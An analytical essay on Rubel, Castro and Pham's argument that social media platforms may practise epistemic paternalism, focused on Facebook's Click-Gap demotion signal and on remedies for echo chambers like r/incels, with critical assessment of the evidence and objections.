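# Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham on Epistemic Paternalism and Misinformation on Social Media

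## The authors, their account of autonomy and their definition of epistemic paternalism

Paternalism is, roughly, acting for someone's good regardless of what that person wants. Epistemic paternalism aims to improve the person's beliefs, as when a teacher decides what a class will learn without asking the students. The philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham argue that social media companies are allowed to treat their users this way, that they are sometimes obliged to, and that doing so can support users' autonomy.

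Rubel directs the Information School at Wisconsin, and Castro works on information ethics, fair machine learning and epistemology, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Affiliate Faculty* page. Pham was at the California Institute of Technology when the main texts appeared. In the essay "Epistemic Paternalism Online" (2020), Castro, Pham and Rubel defended one intervention, Click-Gap, a ranking signal with which Facebook demotes sites whose traffic from Facebook is out of proportion to their traffic from elsewhere. They took a brief account of autonomy from the philosopher John Christman and conceded at the end that such a mild intervention might leave echo chambers in place. They then reworked the essay as chapter 6 of their book *Algorithms and Autonomy* (2021), keeping much of the wording. The chapter relies on a theory of autonomy developed over several earlier chapters,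 and it also proposes measures against echo chambers. A later essay, "Social Media, Emergent Manipulation, and Political Legitimacy" (2022), deals with political influence campaigns and the manipulation of groups.

### The problem they start from

In 1995 Nicholas Negroponte, the founder of MIT's Media Lab, imagined "the Daily Me", a newspaper tailored to each reader's tastes. Rubel, Castro and Pham think that people now more or less have it, and that it has turned out worse than it sounded. Software infers what users like and shows them more of it. They cite figures from 2018 and 2019 showing that two thirds of Americans got news through social media, one in five got it from YouTube, and YouTube's recommendation algorithm accounted for more than 70% of the time people spent on the site.

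They borrow two terms for the result from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. An epistemic bubble is a social structure that leaves out relevant sources of information, and an echo chamber is one that also actively discredits them. The difference matters for remedies because someone who comes across a missing source may well believe it, unless an echo chamber has already led them to distrust it.

Rubel, Castro and Pham open with the example of a woman in Michigan who went to a town hall held by her congressman, Justin Amash, about a month after the release of the Mueller Report on Russian interference in the 2016 US presidential election. She told NBC that she was surprised to hear the report contained anything negative about President Trump, since she had thought it exonerated him. Amash was the only Republican representative calling for impeachment, so she learned otherwise because of where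 she happened to live. The example illustrates well what a bubble is, but it is weaker evidence that social media creates them, because the paper does not say where she had been getting her news.

Their other main example is vaccine hesitancy, which the World Health Organization listed among its ten threats to global health in 2019. They attribute it largely to Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. They call the online information environment "epistemically noxious", and the case for intervening depends heavily on that description being right.

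### Autonomy

Users are supposed to choose what information they consume. Whether a company threatens their autonomy by overriding those choices depends on what autonomy requires. In the book's second chapter, *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility*, Rubel, Castro and Pham start from the idea of self-government and combine two accounts of autonomy that philosophers usually treat as rivals.

Christman's account concerns a person's psychology and requires both competence and authenticity. A person is competent if they have values, can form intentions that serve those values and can reflect on them critically. An attitude is authentic if the person would not feel alienated from it after sustained reflection that includes how they came to hold it. Feeling alienated from an attitude means finding it incompatible with one's sense of who one is over time. A user may therefore be content with a belief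 and still hold it inauthentically, if learning where it came from would lead the user to disown it. The authors group competence and authenticity together as "procedural independence".

Marina Oshana thinks this leaves out too much. Her best-known case is the "angel of the house", a woman who chooses a subservient marriage, values it on reflection, and has no say over the family's money or major decisions. Oshana stipulates that the woman is competent and that her values are authentic, but denies that she is autonomous, because she lacks the actual power to run her own life. She lacks "substantive independence", which requires enough security not to be exposed to other people's arbitrary decisions, the ability to hold different values from the powerful without reprisal, some financial self-sufficiency, and freedom from misinformation that curtails her control over her life. The condition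 about misinformation connects Oshana's theory to news feeds.

Rubel, Castro and Pham do not choose between Christman's and Oshana's accounts of autonomy. They argue that the two mostly agree about which situations wrong people and disagree about why, so a book on algorithms can draw on both. This is reasonable, but they are not fully consistent about authenticity. In chapter 2 they write that authenticity is neither necessary nor sufficient for autonomy, and that its absence is defeasible evidence that something has compromised a person's autonomy. In chapters 5 and 6 they list authentic attitudes among the things autonomy requires. Their defence of Click-Gap relies on this stricter view. On the looser view, showing that misinformation produces inauthentic beliefs would only give a reason to suspect damage to autonomy.

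In the same chapter, Rubel, Castro and Pham write that severely or deliberately constrained information environments deprive even competent people of personal autonomy. They have misinformation and bad feeds in mind, but the description could also fit a platform that hid a great deal from its users for their own good.

### Freedom

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Freedom, Agency, and Information Technology*, develop their account of freedom through cases without interference. In one, a woman may legally vote only with her husband's permission, and he gives it. She votes, but she is unfree because he could have refused. They conclude that freedom requires non-domination, meaning that nobody has arbitrary power over her, an idea they take from the republican tradition and Philip Pettit. In another case, nobody has such power over a wheelchair user, but the polling station has stairs and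 no ramp, so the voter lacks the effective ability to do what the law permits.

Their remaining case is someone raised in an insular religious community whose leaders restrict information and fix social roles. As an adult, this person may have the money to leave but no wish to. Nothing stops them from acting on their preferences, but those preferences formed under conditions that limited what they could imagine wanting. Following Christman, the authors describe this as a deficit in "quality of agency", which depends on whether a person's beliefs and desires are authentic and competently acquired, and whether the person has adequate options and the means to act on them. On their account, freedom requires both non-domination and quality of agency.

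Rubel, Castro and Pham claim only that shortfalls in freedom are bad unless something outweighs them, not that freedom is good in itself. They mention public health mandates as a case where the shortfall may be outweighed. A publisher who shows that a policy restricts freedom has therefore not yet shown that the policy is wrong.

They also count recommendation systems among the existing threats to freedom. YouTube's algorithm originally maximised clicks. In 2012 the company changed it to favour watch time, which then grew by 50% a year until 2015. The change gave an advantage to conspiracy theorists, whose videos hold attention. If Rubel and colleagues are right, the feed is not neutral even before any intervention, and a company can only choose between ways of shaping what people see.

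### The reasonable endorsement test

In *Respecting Persons, What We Owe Them*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) supplement their account of autonomy with a test of what respecting it demands. They draw on Kant, John Rawls, T. M. Scanlon and Derek Parfit to arrive at a "Reasonable Endorsement Test", which permits an action only if it falls under principles that everyone subject to it could reasonably endorse. A person can endorse a principle because it fits their own values or because it is a fair term of social cooperation. Because the second reason is enough, someone can lose out under a policy and still have no reasonable complaint.

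They apply the test to IMPACT, a system that Washington, DC used to score schoolteachers. The city fired roughly the bottom 2% in 2010 and the bottom 5% in 2011. The authors pick out four factors that bear on whether teachers could endorse this:

- **Reliability.** Much of the score came from students' annual test results, and the American Statistical Association has warned that teachers account for only about 1% to 14% of the variability in such results.
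- **Responsibility.** Student poverty, illness or a classroom without air-conditioning can drag down a score, and none of these is the teacher's doing.
- **Stakes.** Teachers might accept the same flawed scores as private feedback. They lost their jobs over them.
- **Relative burden.** The system plausibly fell hardest on teachers in the poorest wards, where minority teachers tend to work.

Rubel and colleagues present these as general criteria for algorithmic systems, so it is a little odd that they never go through them by name when they assess Click-Gap in chapter 6. The targets of a signal would presumably want to know how reliably it picks out bad content.

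In the 2020 essay, Castro and colleagues use a different test, which they take more directly from Scanlon. A policy fails if it exposes anyone to treatment that they could reasonably reject. They develop the test from two things Facebook did. In April 2018 the company cut off outside apps' access to data about users' events. This inconvenienced developers and some users, but it protected other people's private information, so nobody could reasonably reject it. In a week-long experiment on 689,003 users in 2012, Facebook had filtered positive or negative posts out of some of their feeds to see whether moods spread from person to person. Those users could reasonably object, mainly because Facebook used them without giving them a chance to consent, and for little more than curiosity. The verdict in each case depends on harm, respect for persons and the strength of the reasons for acting.

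In the book, the authors say that "could reasonably endorse" plays a similar role to "could reasonably reject", and they expect the two tests to give the same result in the cases they care about. That seems right for Click-Gap. But chapter 6 drops the separate principle against using people without the possibility of consent, which a good part of the 2020 argument relies on.

### What makes an act paternalistic

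The authors take their starting definition from the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, who wrote the entry on paternalism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On this standard view, one person acts paternalistically toward another when three conditions hold:

- **Interference.** The act interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy.
- **Non-consent.** The other person has not consented.
- **Improvement.** The agent acts just because the act will improve the other person's welfare or otherwise promote their good.

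The authors argue that Click-Gap does not meet the interference condition with respect to ordinary users, so it isn't paternalism on this definition. They think the definition is wrong, and they use cases from Shane Ryan to show it.

In Smoke Alarm, Molly worries about her friend Ray, who gets distracted while cooking and has no alarm in his flat. She thinks he would agree that he needs one but never buy it, and would refuse if she offered to buy it for him. So she buys one and brings it to him, expecting him to accept and install it. (In the 2020 version, which is Ryan's own, the pair are a mother and a son proud of his new independence.) Ray remains free to do as he likes and acquires no attitude he would reject. Yet it seems to the authors that Molly has acted paternalistically, because she set out to get round his choice.

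This case is their main reason for giving up the interference condition, but a defender of the standard view might not share the intuition behind it, since presenting someone with a fait accompli does put some pressure on them. Dworkin calls interference the trickiest condition to capture and gives his own hard case, in which a father who doubts one child's financial sense leaves the money to another child, to be spent in the first one's interests. The first child had no legal claim to the money, so it's hard to say what the father interfered with.

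Rubel, Castro and Pham argue against Dworkin's non-consent condition using Ryan's example of a Victorian wife who has absorbed the sexist norms of her society and wants her husband to make her important decisions. He does so for her own good, and although she consents, his conduct still looks paternalistic. Dworkin could use the authors' own theory of autonomy to keep the condition, replying that her consent does not count if her wish is the product of oppressive norms and she would disown it on reflection.

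The counterexample to the improvement condition is a variation on Smoke Alarm in which the alarm makes Ray careless and he starts a fire. Molly's gift was still paternalistic even though it backfired, so what matters must be what she expected. This is correct, but it is an objection to only one wording of the condition. In another version of the encyclopedia entry, Dworkin writes that the agent acts "only because X believes" the act will help, and the fire is not a counterexample to that wording.

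Ryan (2015), in *Paternalism*, replaces the three conditions with two. As the authors state them, the agent acts irrespective of what she believes the other person's wishes to be, and she acts just because she judges that the act might or will advance that person's ends. The first condition refers to beliefs because someone might override another's wishes while sincerely thinking that he was following them. Ryan also thinks that the looser conditions cover policies that steer large numbers of strangers without forbidding them anything. Such policies are much closer to what a platform does than Molly's gift is.

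### From welfare to knowledge

Ryan's definition would cover Click-Gap only if Facebook judged that better-informed users are better off. The authors do not want to depend on that, because knowing more does not always make people better off. Knowing the distance between two random grains of sand in the Sahara benefits no one, and learning how a film ends can spoil it. In the book they add Bernard Williams's case of a father whose son was lost at sea and who keeps his sanity by believing, against the odds, that the son is alive.

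They therefore define epistemic paternalism in terms of knowledge instead of welfare. It is acting irrespective of what one believes a person's wishes to be, just because one judges that the act might or will make that person epistemically better off. They take the meaning of "epistemically better off" from Ahlstrom-Vij's *Epistemic Paternalism* (2013). A person is epistemically better off after improving in at least one epistemic respect, and getting worse in none, on a question that interests them. One such respect is reliability, a high ratio of true beliefs to false ones. "Worse in none" is demanding, but the definition requires only that the agent judge that the act *might* meet this standard, so an act can easily be epistemically paternalistic without making anyone epistemically better off.

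The motive clause is harder to satisfy. Jackson points out in *What's Epistemic about Epistemic Paternalism?* that people rarely interfere with others' beliefs for purely epistemic reasons. A judge who keeps misleading evidence from a jury wants the jurors to believe the truth, but mostly wants the guilty convicted and the innocent freed. A strict reading of "just because" would exclude the judge, and presumably most of what a large company does. Rubel, Castro and Pham need a looser reading, but Jackson doubts that an act with mixed motives is distinctively epistemic paternalism.

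Ahlstrom-Vij counts a practice as epistemically paternalistic only if it interferes with people's freedom to conduct inquiry as they see fit, without consulting them, for the sake of their epistemic good. Castro and colleagues drop the interference condition, and describe this as a difference of focus more than a philosophical dispute. That somewhat understates the difference, because every instance of paternalism on his definition restricts someone's freedom of inquiry and so needs a justification, while many instances on theirs restrict nothing. A reader who applies his definition to their conclusion that epistemic paternalism should be routine online will think they are recommending something far more intrusive than they are.

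Rubel, Castro and Pham drop the requirement of interference, which makes their definition broader. Jackson doubts that handing a friend an interesting book is paternalistic, and proposes that the interference with someone's inquiry must be intentional and significant. On the authors' definition, giving the book is paternalistic if the giver acts for the friend's enlightenment and regardless of the friend's wishes. They can accept this because they do not use the word as a criticism. If an act can be paternalistic without reducing anyone's freedom, calling it paternalistic does not settle whether it is wrong. They say that the assessment should depend on well-being, autonomy, freedom and other values.

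Someone could still object to the disregard for people's wishes, apart from any effect on their freedom. Rubel and colleagues write that paternalism is an affront, when it is one, because it supplants a person's ability to act on their own reasons out of some distrust of their agency. Such distrust can be insulting even without interference. Ryan answers a version of this objection by arguing that acting regardless of someone's wishes doesn't necessarily show a lack of respect for their autonomy. That is plausible for a friend with a smoke alarm, but less obvious for a company that has no personal relationship with the people whose feeds it changes.

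## Whether a platform may demote misinformation

### How Click-Gap works

Facebook announced Click-Gap in April 2019 as one of many signals that decide how high a post appears in a user's News Feed. Rubel, Castro and Pham describe it purely in terms of traffic, but the company's announcement differs slightly. According to *Remove, Reduce, Inform* (Rosen and Lyons, 2019), Facebook compares a site's clicks from Facebook with its place in the "web graph", a map of the links between sites. Sites with few links in and out are at the edges of the map. If one of these sites gets a great many clicks from Facebook, it may be doing well in the News Feed without having earned any authority elsewhere, and Facebook takes this as a sign of low quality.

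The figures below are invented, purely for illustration.

| Site | Monthly visits from Facebook | Monthly visits from elsewhere | Other sites linking to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news site | 900,000 | 30,000 | 40 |
| Large newspaper | 5,000,000 | 45,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Small honest newsletter | 18,000 | 2,000 | 15 |

The calculation doesn't depend on whether an article is true. The fake news site gets 30 visits from Facebook for every visit from elsewhere, so Facebook demotes its posts. The newspaper gets one for every nine, so Facebook doesn't demote it. Whether Facebook demotes the newsletter depends on a formula that Rosen and Lyons do not give. If Facebook subtracts visits from elsewhere from its own, the newsletter's gap is 16,000 visits against the fake news site's 870,000, and it probably avoids demotion. If Facebook divides, as the word "disproportionate" in the announcement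 suggests, the newsletter's ratio is nine to one and it looks much more like the fake news site than like the newspaper. Counting links doesn't help the newsletter either, since it has 1,200 Facebook visits per linking site and the newspaper has 25.

### Whether it is epistemic paternalism

Rubel, Castro and Pham count Click-Gap as epistemic paternalism because they think Facebook adopted it to make users better informed and would keep it whatever users wanted. As evidence of the motive, they cite Adam Mosseri, then head of News Feed, who said that technology companies share a responsibility with newsrooms and teachers to fight misinformation. They think his comparison with teachers is apt. They also argue that, because Facebook was responding to pressure from the public and from governments, it would not drop Click-Gap if users objected, or switch it off for those who did.

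The evidence about Facebook's motive for Click-Gap is weaker than it seems. Mosseri's statement dates from April 2017, two years before Click-Gap, so it can only show what Facebook wanted from its campaign against false news in general.

Donohue (2023), in *Click-Gap, paternalism, and tech giants' relationships with their users*, argues that Click-Gap is not paternalistic. One of her objections is that the definition covers too much. Under Ryan's definition, from which Rubel, Castro and Pham derive their own, a driver acts paternalistically if she stops at a red light solely because she judges that the pedestrian in front of her will be better off not being hit, without caring whether the pedestrian would prefer her to keep going. The epistemic version has the same problem, because it counts someone as an epistemic paternalist for declining to repeat a false rumour solely because it would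 mislead the listeners, regardless of what they would like to hear.

Rubel, Castro and Pham can accept these results, just as they can accept that giving a friend a book may be paternalistic. But then calling Click-Gap paternalistic tells us very little about it. Donohue adds that the easiest way for a company to avoid the label would be to stop caring whether its users are well informed, which would be absurd advice. This is an objection to anyone who thinks the label counts against a policy. Rubel and colleagues don't, so their disagreement with Donohue here is largely about whether the word is worth using. *Epistemic benevolence*, which also considers the label mistaken, gives some reason to avoid it: paternalism in general faces strong challenges to its permissibility, and calling a policy paternalistic invites them.

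In the other objections, Donohue accepts the definition but denies that Click-Gap fits it. One objection concerns the words "just because". Donohue thinks it very unlikely that Meta, as Facebook's parent company is now called, had no commercial motive. Donohue is surely right, so Rubel, Castro and Pham need the looser reading that they already needed to answer Jackson's example of the judge.

She also notes, in a footnote, that Meta adopted the change partly because its research suggested that users wanted it. Facebook's *People, Publishers, the Community* (2019), a companion to the announcement, supports her. It lists the disproportionate-traffic signal under content that is "broadly disliked", alongside clickbait and pages full of disruptive ads. It discusses misinformation under a different heading, for content that "individual people might want to see" but that Facebook has decided is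 bad for the community. In *Facebook's battle against disinformation adds a new weapon*, Ingram and Collins (2019) report that Tessa Lyons, who ran the integrity side of News Feed, told reporters that Click-Gap would help fight low-quality content "that people don't want to see".

Rubel, Castro and Pham could answer that Facebook would have gone ahead anyway, and that some users surely did want the demoted content. Still, the example seems awkward. Facebook's practice of demoting posts that fact-checkers have rated false would fit the definition better, since Facebook openly says it does this to content some people want.

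### The argument for permissibility

Whether or not Click-Gap deserves the name, the moral argument for it can stand on its own. Put in steps, it runs:

1. Click-Gap leaves users' autonomy and freedom intact.
2. It does not harm users.
3. The publishers it demotes have no weighty complaint.
4. It prevents serious harm and protects users from beliefs they would disown.
5. So everyone affected could reasonably endorse it, and Facebook may adopt it.

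Rubel, Castro and Pham also argue that Facebook is required, not just permitted, to adopt policies like Click-Gap. In their view, people who come to believe falsehoods because of fake news, and people who catch diseases because others refused vaccines, have a very strong claim against a company that does nothing.

### Users' autonomy and freedom

If Click-Gap works, some people will end up with different beliefs, for example about vaccine safety. Rubel and colleagues argue that influence alone does not damage autonomy, which depends on whether people would endorse the resulting beliefs on reflection. Since people typically want their beliefs to be accurate and justified, they should endorse beliefs they formed while seeing less misinformation. Click-Gap also leaves users free to post what they like and follow whom they like.

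A user might complain that Facebook didn't ask before taking away the chance to see more fake news. Castro and colleagues answer that consent matters when someone uses a person, that is, intends the person's presence or participation to help achieve an end. Facebook's mood experiment used people in this sense. Click-Gap affects users who would have liked more fake news, but it doesn't use them, because it would work just as well if they weren't there.

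A harder case is someone who wants to oppose vaccines no matter what, perhaps because belonging to a community of conspiracy theorists matters more to them than being right. Rubel, Castro and Pham concede that changing this person's mind might undercut their autonomy, but they doubt that Click-Gap could do it, because its touch is "far too light". Similarly, they argue that Click-Gap will not sway dogmatic sceptics of the medical establishment and will help the others find the truth.

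Some people seem to fall in between. Imagine a mother who distrusts drug companies, is undecided about a vaccine, and judges its safety partly by how often she sees reports of side effects. Facebook demotes the sites that carry these reports, so she sees fewer of them and concludes that the vaccine is safe. She isn't dogmatic, because her mind changed, and her new belief is true. But she never encountered a better argument. If she found out that a company had made the reports less visible, she might well disown the belief, which would make it inauthentic on Rubel, Castro and Pham's own account.

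Their best answer would be that her earlier impression was no more her own than the later one, because publishers who had learned to game the News Feed had inflated the number of reports she saw. This is convincing if the reports were fabricated, but much less so if the demoted sites also carried genuine ones.

If Click-Gap is too light an intervention to sway committed opponents of vaccination, it can prevent illness only by influencing undecided people like her. Rubel, Castro and Pham therefore cannot treat such people as rare exceptions.

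### Whether users lose anything

Rubel and colleagues discuss harm to users in only one sentence, where they call it implausible. Two philosophers writing about epistemic paternalism in general give reasons to doubt that judgment, at least where the harm is to someone's knowledge.

Simpson (2022), in *Norms of Inquiry, Student-Led Learning, and Epistemic Paternalism*, imagines that, at a library, you overhear a novice who wants to read about the Vietnam War. You know that one of the books is unreliable, so you hide it until she has gone. This may not help her, because her interests may change as she reads, perhaps towards war photography or the battles her father fought in, and the unreliable book might have been a good place to start for some of these. You would have found out more by asking her. Simpson adds that people differ in temperament, so at a given moment one person may learn more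 from new information and another from thinking over what they already know.

This counts against the comparison with teachers. Good teachers set a syllabus but also adapt it to their students' interests, and Simpson doubts that education is much of a precedent for controlling information without consulting anyone. The argument is weaker against Click-Gap itself. Demoting an article is more like moving the book to a lower shelf than hiding it, and Facebook does consult users to some extent, through surveys about whether posts were worth their time. Simpson also accepts that it is futile just to hope that truth will win out on social media.

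Joshi (2025) describes a different kind of loss in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*. In his example, Mustard knows that Wadsworth killed Green. He hides from Peacock that Scarlett left the mansion that evening, because he fears that Peacock will wrongly suspect Scarlett. Peacock correctly identifies the murderer. But she knew other things about Scarlett that Mustard didn't, and had she known that Scarlett left, she would have worked out that Scarlett was involved in Wadsworth's insurance fraud. Joshi calls such side effects "epistemic spillovers". Avoiding them takes a good idea of what else the other person knows, which Facebook can hardly have for each of its users.

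The problem is worse for Click-Gap than for fact-checking individual articles, because Click-Gap demotes whole domains. It demotes a site's accurate report on a hospital's finances along with its false report on the hospital's vaccines. But Joshi is mainly worried about experts who withhold evidence altogether, and demoting a site that publishes little except fabrications affects few accurate reports. So Rubel, Castro and Pham should probably claim that the expected harm to users is small, rather than that there is none. Whether it is small for readers of the honest newsletter depends on how often Facebook demotes sites like it.

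### Publishers and the charge of censorship

Publishers objected as soon as Facebook announced the policy. The Western Journal's *Facebook's New 'Click-Gap' Is Anti-Free Speech* predicted that the main effect would be to give "the establishment media another step up". This complaint is to be expected, but it comes from an interested party and is not evidence of Click-Gap's actual effects.

Rubel and colleagues do not discuss censorship under that name. Their reply has to come from what they say about publishers' autonomy, freedom and interests, and it has roughly these parts:

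- **The content stays up.** Facebook does not remove anything, and publishers can go on posting.
- **Other routes remain open.** Click-Gap makes one method less effective, namely posting material that does well on Facebook and nowhere else. Publishers can still promote their ideas in other ways, including ways that respect users more.
- **Spreading misinformation is not a fair term of cooperation.** Autonomy involves pursuing one's interests on terms that others can accept. Someone who pollutes what everybody else reads is not doing that, so a limit on it does not reduce any freedom worth protecting.

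Castro and colleagues add that Click-Gap doesn't use publishers as a means to anything. Facebook would be using them that way if it tried to deter others by publicly shaming those it caught.

This reply seems strong against a publisher of fabricated stories. Its weakest part is the point about content staying up, because a post that hardly anyone sees is worth little to its publisher, and a company with Facebook's reach can do a lot to silence people without deleting anything. But a publisher has no obvious right to Facebook's help in reaching people, least of all for stories it knows to be false.

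The honest newsletter, by contrast, has not misled anyone, so Rubel, Castro and Pham cannot say that it broke fair terms of cooperation. Advising it to promote its ideas more respectfully does not help either, since it already promotes them respectfully. Only the first two parts of the reply still apply, and if 90% of its readers come from Facebook, the other routes to readers would not help it much in the short run. Rubel, Castro and Pham call the demoted publishers "purveyors" of fake news or low-quality content throughout, which assumes that the signal identified the right publishers.

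Applying their own criteria from the case of the Washington schoolteachers would have shown this. Nobody outside Facebook knows how reliably Click-Gap separates fake news from small publications. It isn't the newsletter's fault that few sites link to it. The newsletter may lose income, and the burden falls mainly on small and new publishers. Donohue also worries that the policy may favour mainstream media over independent publications, but sets this aside as a separate question.

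Click-Gap may still be permissible. The newsletter's editor could reasonably endorse a signal that was rarely wrong, especially if mistakes could be corrected. Facebook may also reduce the problem by combining Click-Gap with other signs of low quality, since it describes the signal as a way to "better target known types" of bad content. But Rosen and Lyons mention a right of appeal only for posts that Facebook removes, and they describe no notice or appeal for a site that Click-Gap demotes. Rubel, Castro and Pham therefore haven't shown that *all* affected parties could reasonably endorse the policy.

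### How much demotion achieves

Whether such drawbacks are acceptable depends on the benefits. Rubel and colleagues write that policies like Click-Gap have proved "quite effective", and they support this with a single figure, a fall of about 75% in the sharing of fake news. The figure comes from Chiou and Tucker's *Fake News and Advertising on Social Media* (2018), a study of Facebook's November 2016 ban on advertisements that linked to fake news, not of a policy like Click-Gap. Chiou and Tucker compared how often people shared misleading articles about childhood vaccines on Facebook and on Twitter, which had made no such change, before and after the ban. In their 354 observations, half from each platform, shares on Facebook fell by 75% relative to Twitter after the ban.

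That is a large effect, but the ban stopped publishers from buying attention, whereas Click-Gap reduces the attention they get for free. We can't tell from the study whether Click-Gap is more effective than the ban or much less effective.

Donohue cites a different study as some evidence that "Click-Gap and related interventions" have worked. In an earlier version, *Trends in the Diffusion of Misinformation on Social Media* (2018), Allcott, Gentzkow and Yu tracked 570 sites known for false stories. Facebook users' engagements with these sites fell from about 200 million a month at the end of 2016 to about 70 million in mid-2018, while shares on Twitter kept rising. The ratio of Facebook engagements to Twitter shares fell from about 45 to 1 around the election to about 15 to 1 at the end of the study period. But the data stop in July 2018, nine months before Facebook announced Click-Gap, so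 they cannot show that it had any effect.

They are still relevant to demotion more broadly, because Facebook had by then started ranking false stories lower. Allcott and colleagues think Facebook's changes are a plausible cause of the fall, though they call the comparison "only suggestive". For instance, some publishers may have changed their domain names to avoid detection, and the researchers would have missed their new sites.

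The most direct evidence concerns a related policy, under which Facebook demotes groups and websites that repeatedly share misinformation. In *Measuring the effect of Facebook's downranking interventions against groups and websites* (2022), Emmanuel Vincent, Héloïse Théro and Shaden Shabayek identified repeat offenders from fact-checkers' ratings and found that engagement per post fell significantly after an offender had published two or more links rated "false".

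So demotion probably reduces engagement, but it doesn't seem to reform publishers. Rappler reported Vincent as saying that the offenders did not change their behaviour in the long run. He also called Facebook's ninety-day penalty extremely short for accounts that had published more than a hundred false items in two years. This is a difficulty for Rubel, Castro and Pham's suggestion that demoted publishers can turn to more respectful methods, because the worst publishers apparently don't want to, even though they can.

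Less engagement with fake news also does not necessarily mean less illness. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), Jennifer Allen and colleagues found that misleading content which fact-checkers had not flagged was less persuasive than flagged misinformation. But many more people saw the unflagged content, so it produced more vaccine scepticism overall. Click-Gap is badly suited to this problem because a large newspaper is at the centre of the web graph even when its headline is misleading. However, fewer people may have seen the flagged content partly because Facebook was already demoting it, in which case the finding understates what demotion achieves.

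Rubel, Castro and Pham also claim that demotion benefits autonomy, citing research that Chiou and Tucker summarise. Only 12% of US adults are proficient in health literacy, and only half of low-income parents of children with special healthcare needs felt comfortable judging the quality of health websites. People in this position can easily pick up beliefs that they would reject if they knew the source. This supports the idea that demoting bad sources can protect autonomy, but how much Click-Gap protects it depends, again, on which sites it demotes.

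### Whether Facebook must act

The claim that Facebook must adopt policies like Click-Gap is more plausible if it means that Facebook must do something effective about misinformation, rather than that it must use this particular signal. A person who caught measles because of a false story has a complaint against a company that spread the story and did nothing. But it is hard to see why that person should care whether Facebook demotes the story because of its traffic or because a fact-checker rated it false. If fact-checking catches more fabrications and fewer honest newsletters, it is also better for publishers. However, it is hard to do at scale, since Rosen and Lyons concede that there are not enough professional fact-checkers in the world.

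In January 2025 Meta announced that in the United States it would end its fact-checking programme, stop demoting posts that fact-checkers had rated, and rely on Community Notes, a system in which users write and rate corrections. The announcement did not by itself end Click-Gap, which does not need fact-checkers. If Rubel and colleagues are right about what Facebook owes people, it would be wrong for Meta to give up demotion unless Community Notes or something else protects users about as well.

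## Measures against echo chambers

Rubel, Castro and Pham think that a measure like Click-Gap may pop some epistemic bubbles but will probably be powerless against echo chambers. Demotion makes room in the feed for better sources, but that does little for people who already distrust them. Click-Gap also works on links to outside websites, and members of a closed forum can spend their time reading one another's posts instead.

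### r/incels

Rubel, Castro and Pham use the example of r/incels, one of roughly two million message boards on Reddit, called subreddits. Volunteer moderators run each one. "Incel" is short for "involuntary celibate", a term that a woman using the pseudonym Alana Boltwood coined in the early 1990s for a friendly, inclusive online support group. Misogyny dominated several of the sites that followed. In 2014 Elliot Rodger, who called himself an incel, murdered six people in Isla Vista, California. Members of r/incels often called him "Saint Elliot", according to a petition against the forum. Reddit banned r/incels in November 2017 for content that encouraged violence. Rubel, Castro and Pham accept the ban because people were at risk of physical harm, and ask what Reddit could have done earlier.

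Rubel, Castro and Pham argue that r/incels was an echo chamber because it shut out people who would have disagreed and taught its members to despise them. Moderators banned users who objected to the hate speech, and members had contemptuous names for women and for outsiders ("normies"). The evidence is a little thin. The claim that moderators banned dissenters comes from the petition to close the forum. The report that moderators banned women "on sight" concerns r/braincels, another incel forum, which Reddit banned in 2019.

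In an interview with Godfrey (2024) for *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media*, the marketing researcher Justin Huang said that moderators in a study of over a hundred Reddit communities were more likely to remove comments that opposed their own politics. Strong commitment to a cause seems to make this bias worse. Nautilus' *The Anonymous Culture Cops of the Internet* describes research in which people whose identity was strongly fused with a cause removed almost 30% of the comments they disagreed with and about 16% of those they agreed with. Other participants removed about 20% of both.

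### Technological seduction

Rubel, Castro and Pham draw on *Technological Seduction and Self-Radicalization* (Alfano, Carter and Cheong, 2018) to explain how members drift towards extreme views. That paper divides seduction into four steps: the seducer conveys "I know what you're thinking", the other person agrees, the seducer suggests doing something, and the other person goes along with it.

Alfano and colleagues think websites can seduce users in two ways. In top-down seduction, designers choose the categories. When the news site The Daily Caller listed only defence, education and energy under "The Issues", readers might have come to accept that these were the issues they cared about. In bottom-up seduction, software bases its suggestions on what the user and similar people did before. Someone who types "alt" to look up alternative energy may get the suggestion "alt right", watch a news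 clip about a white nationalist, and let YouTube keep playing videos until it reaches a white supremacist's channel. Each click shapes the next suggestion, so the person becomes increasingly hard to divert.

Rubel, Castro and Pham apply this to two incels with the pseudonyms Abe and John. Abe was 19 and lonely when he went online for support. He was already inclined to think that he was an especially bad case and that women were cruel, and other incels agreed with him. As he spent more time with them, he became more fatalistic about dating and more cynical about women. John was struck by how similar the other men's situations were to his own.

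The first two steps of seduction fit these cases well, but it's less clear that the seduction was technological. Other members told Abe what he was already thinking, and he had gone looking for them. We also can't tell from two cases how many members become more extreme after they join and how many are already extreme when they arrive. Party politics provides some evidence for the second possibility. According to the University of Toronto's *Influx of right-wing users led to much greater Reddit polarization*, new users accounted for a disproportionate share of the growing polarisation on Reddit before the 2016 election. If incel forums are similar, keeping new people out may matter more than changing the minds of existing members.

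### Access to opposing reasons

One of Rubel, Castro and Pham's two proposals is to make arguments against the group's beliefs easier to find. They start from the journalist Geoffrey Fowler's idea, discussed by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, of an "opposing viewpoint button" on Facebook that would turn all the conservative viewpoints in a user's feed into liberal ones, or the reverse. Such a button might not make much sense on a subreddit, so they suggest a link in the subreddit's menu instead. It could lead to a statement by a dissenting group, or to a space where people who disagree can exchange reasons. Adding the link would be epistemic paternalism if Reddit did it unilaterally to improve members' beliefs.

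Rubel, Castro and Pham think that providing the link would clearly be permissible. They argue that it would not harm members, who could go on posting and discussing whatever they liked. Anyone who changed their mind would do so through "the cool exchange of reasons", and so could not be alienated from the result. This is more convincing than the corresponding argument for Click-Gap. The undecided mother in the vaccine example changed her mind because she saw fewer reports of side effects, whereas a member who follows the link has read an argument. It is too strong to say that members could not be alienated, since a statement can mislead, but they would be free to answer it.

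Rubel, Castro and Pham concede that many members of the echo chamber would ignore the link, and that anyone it persuaded would probably leave or be thrown out, so the echo chamber would survive.

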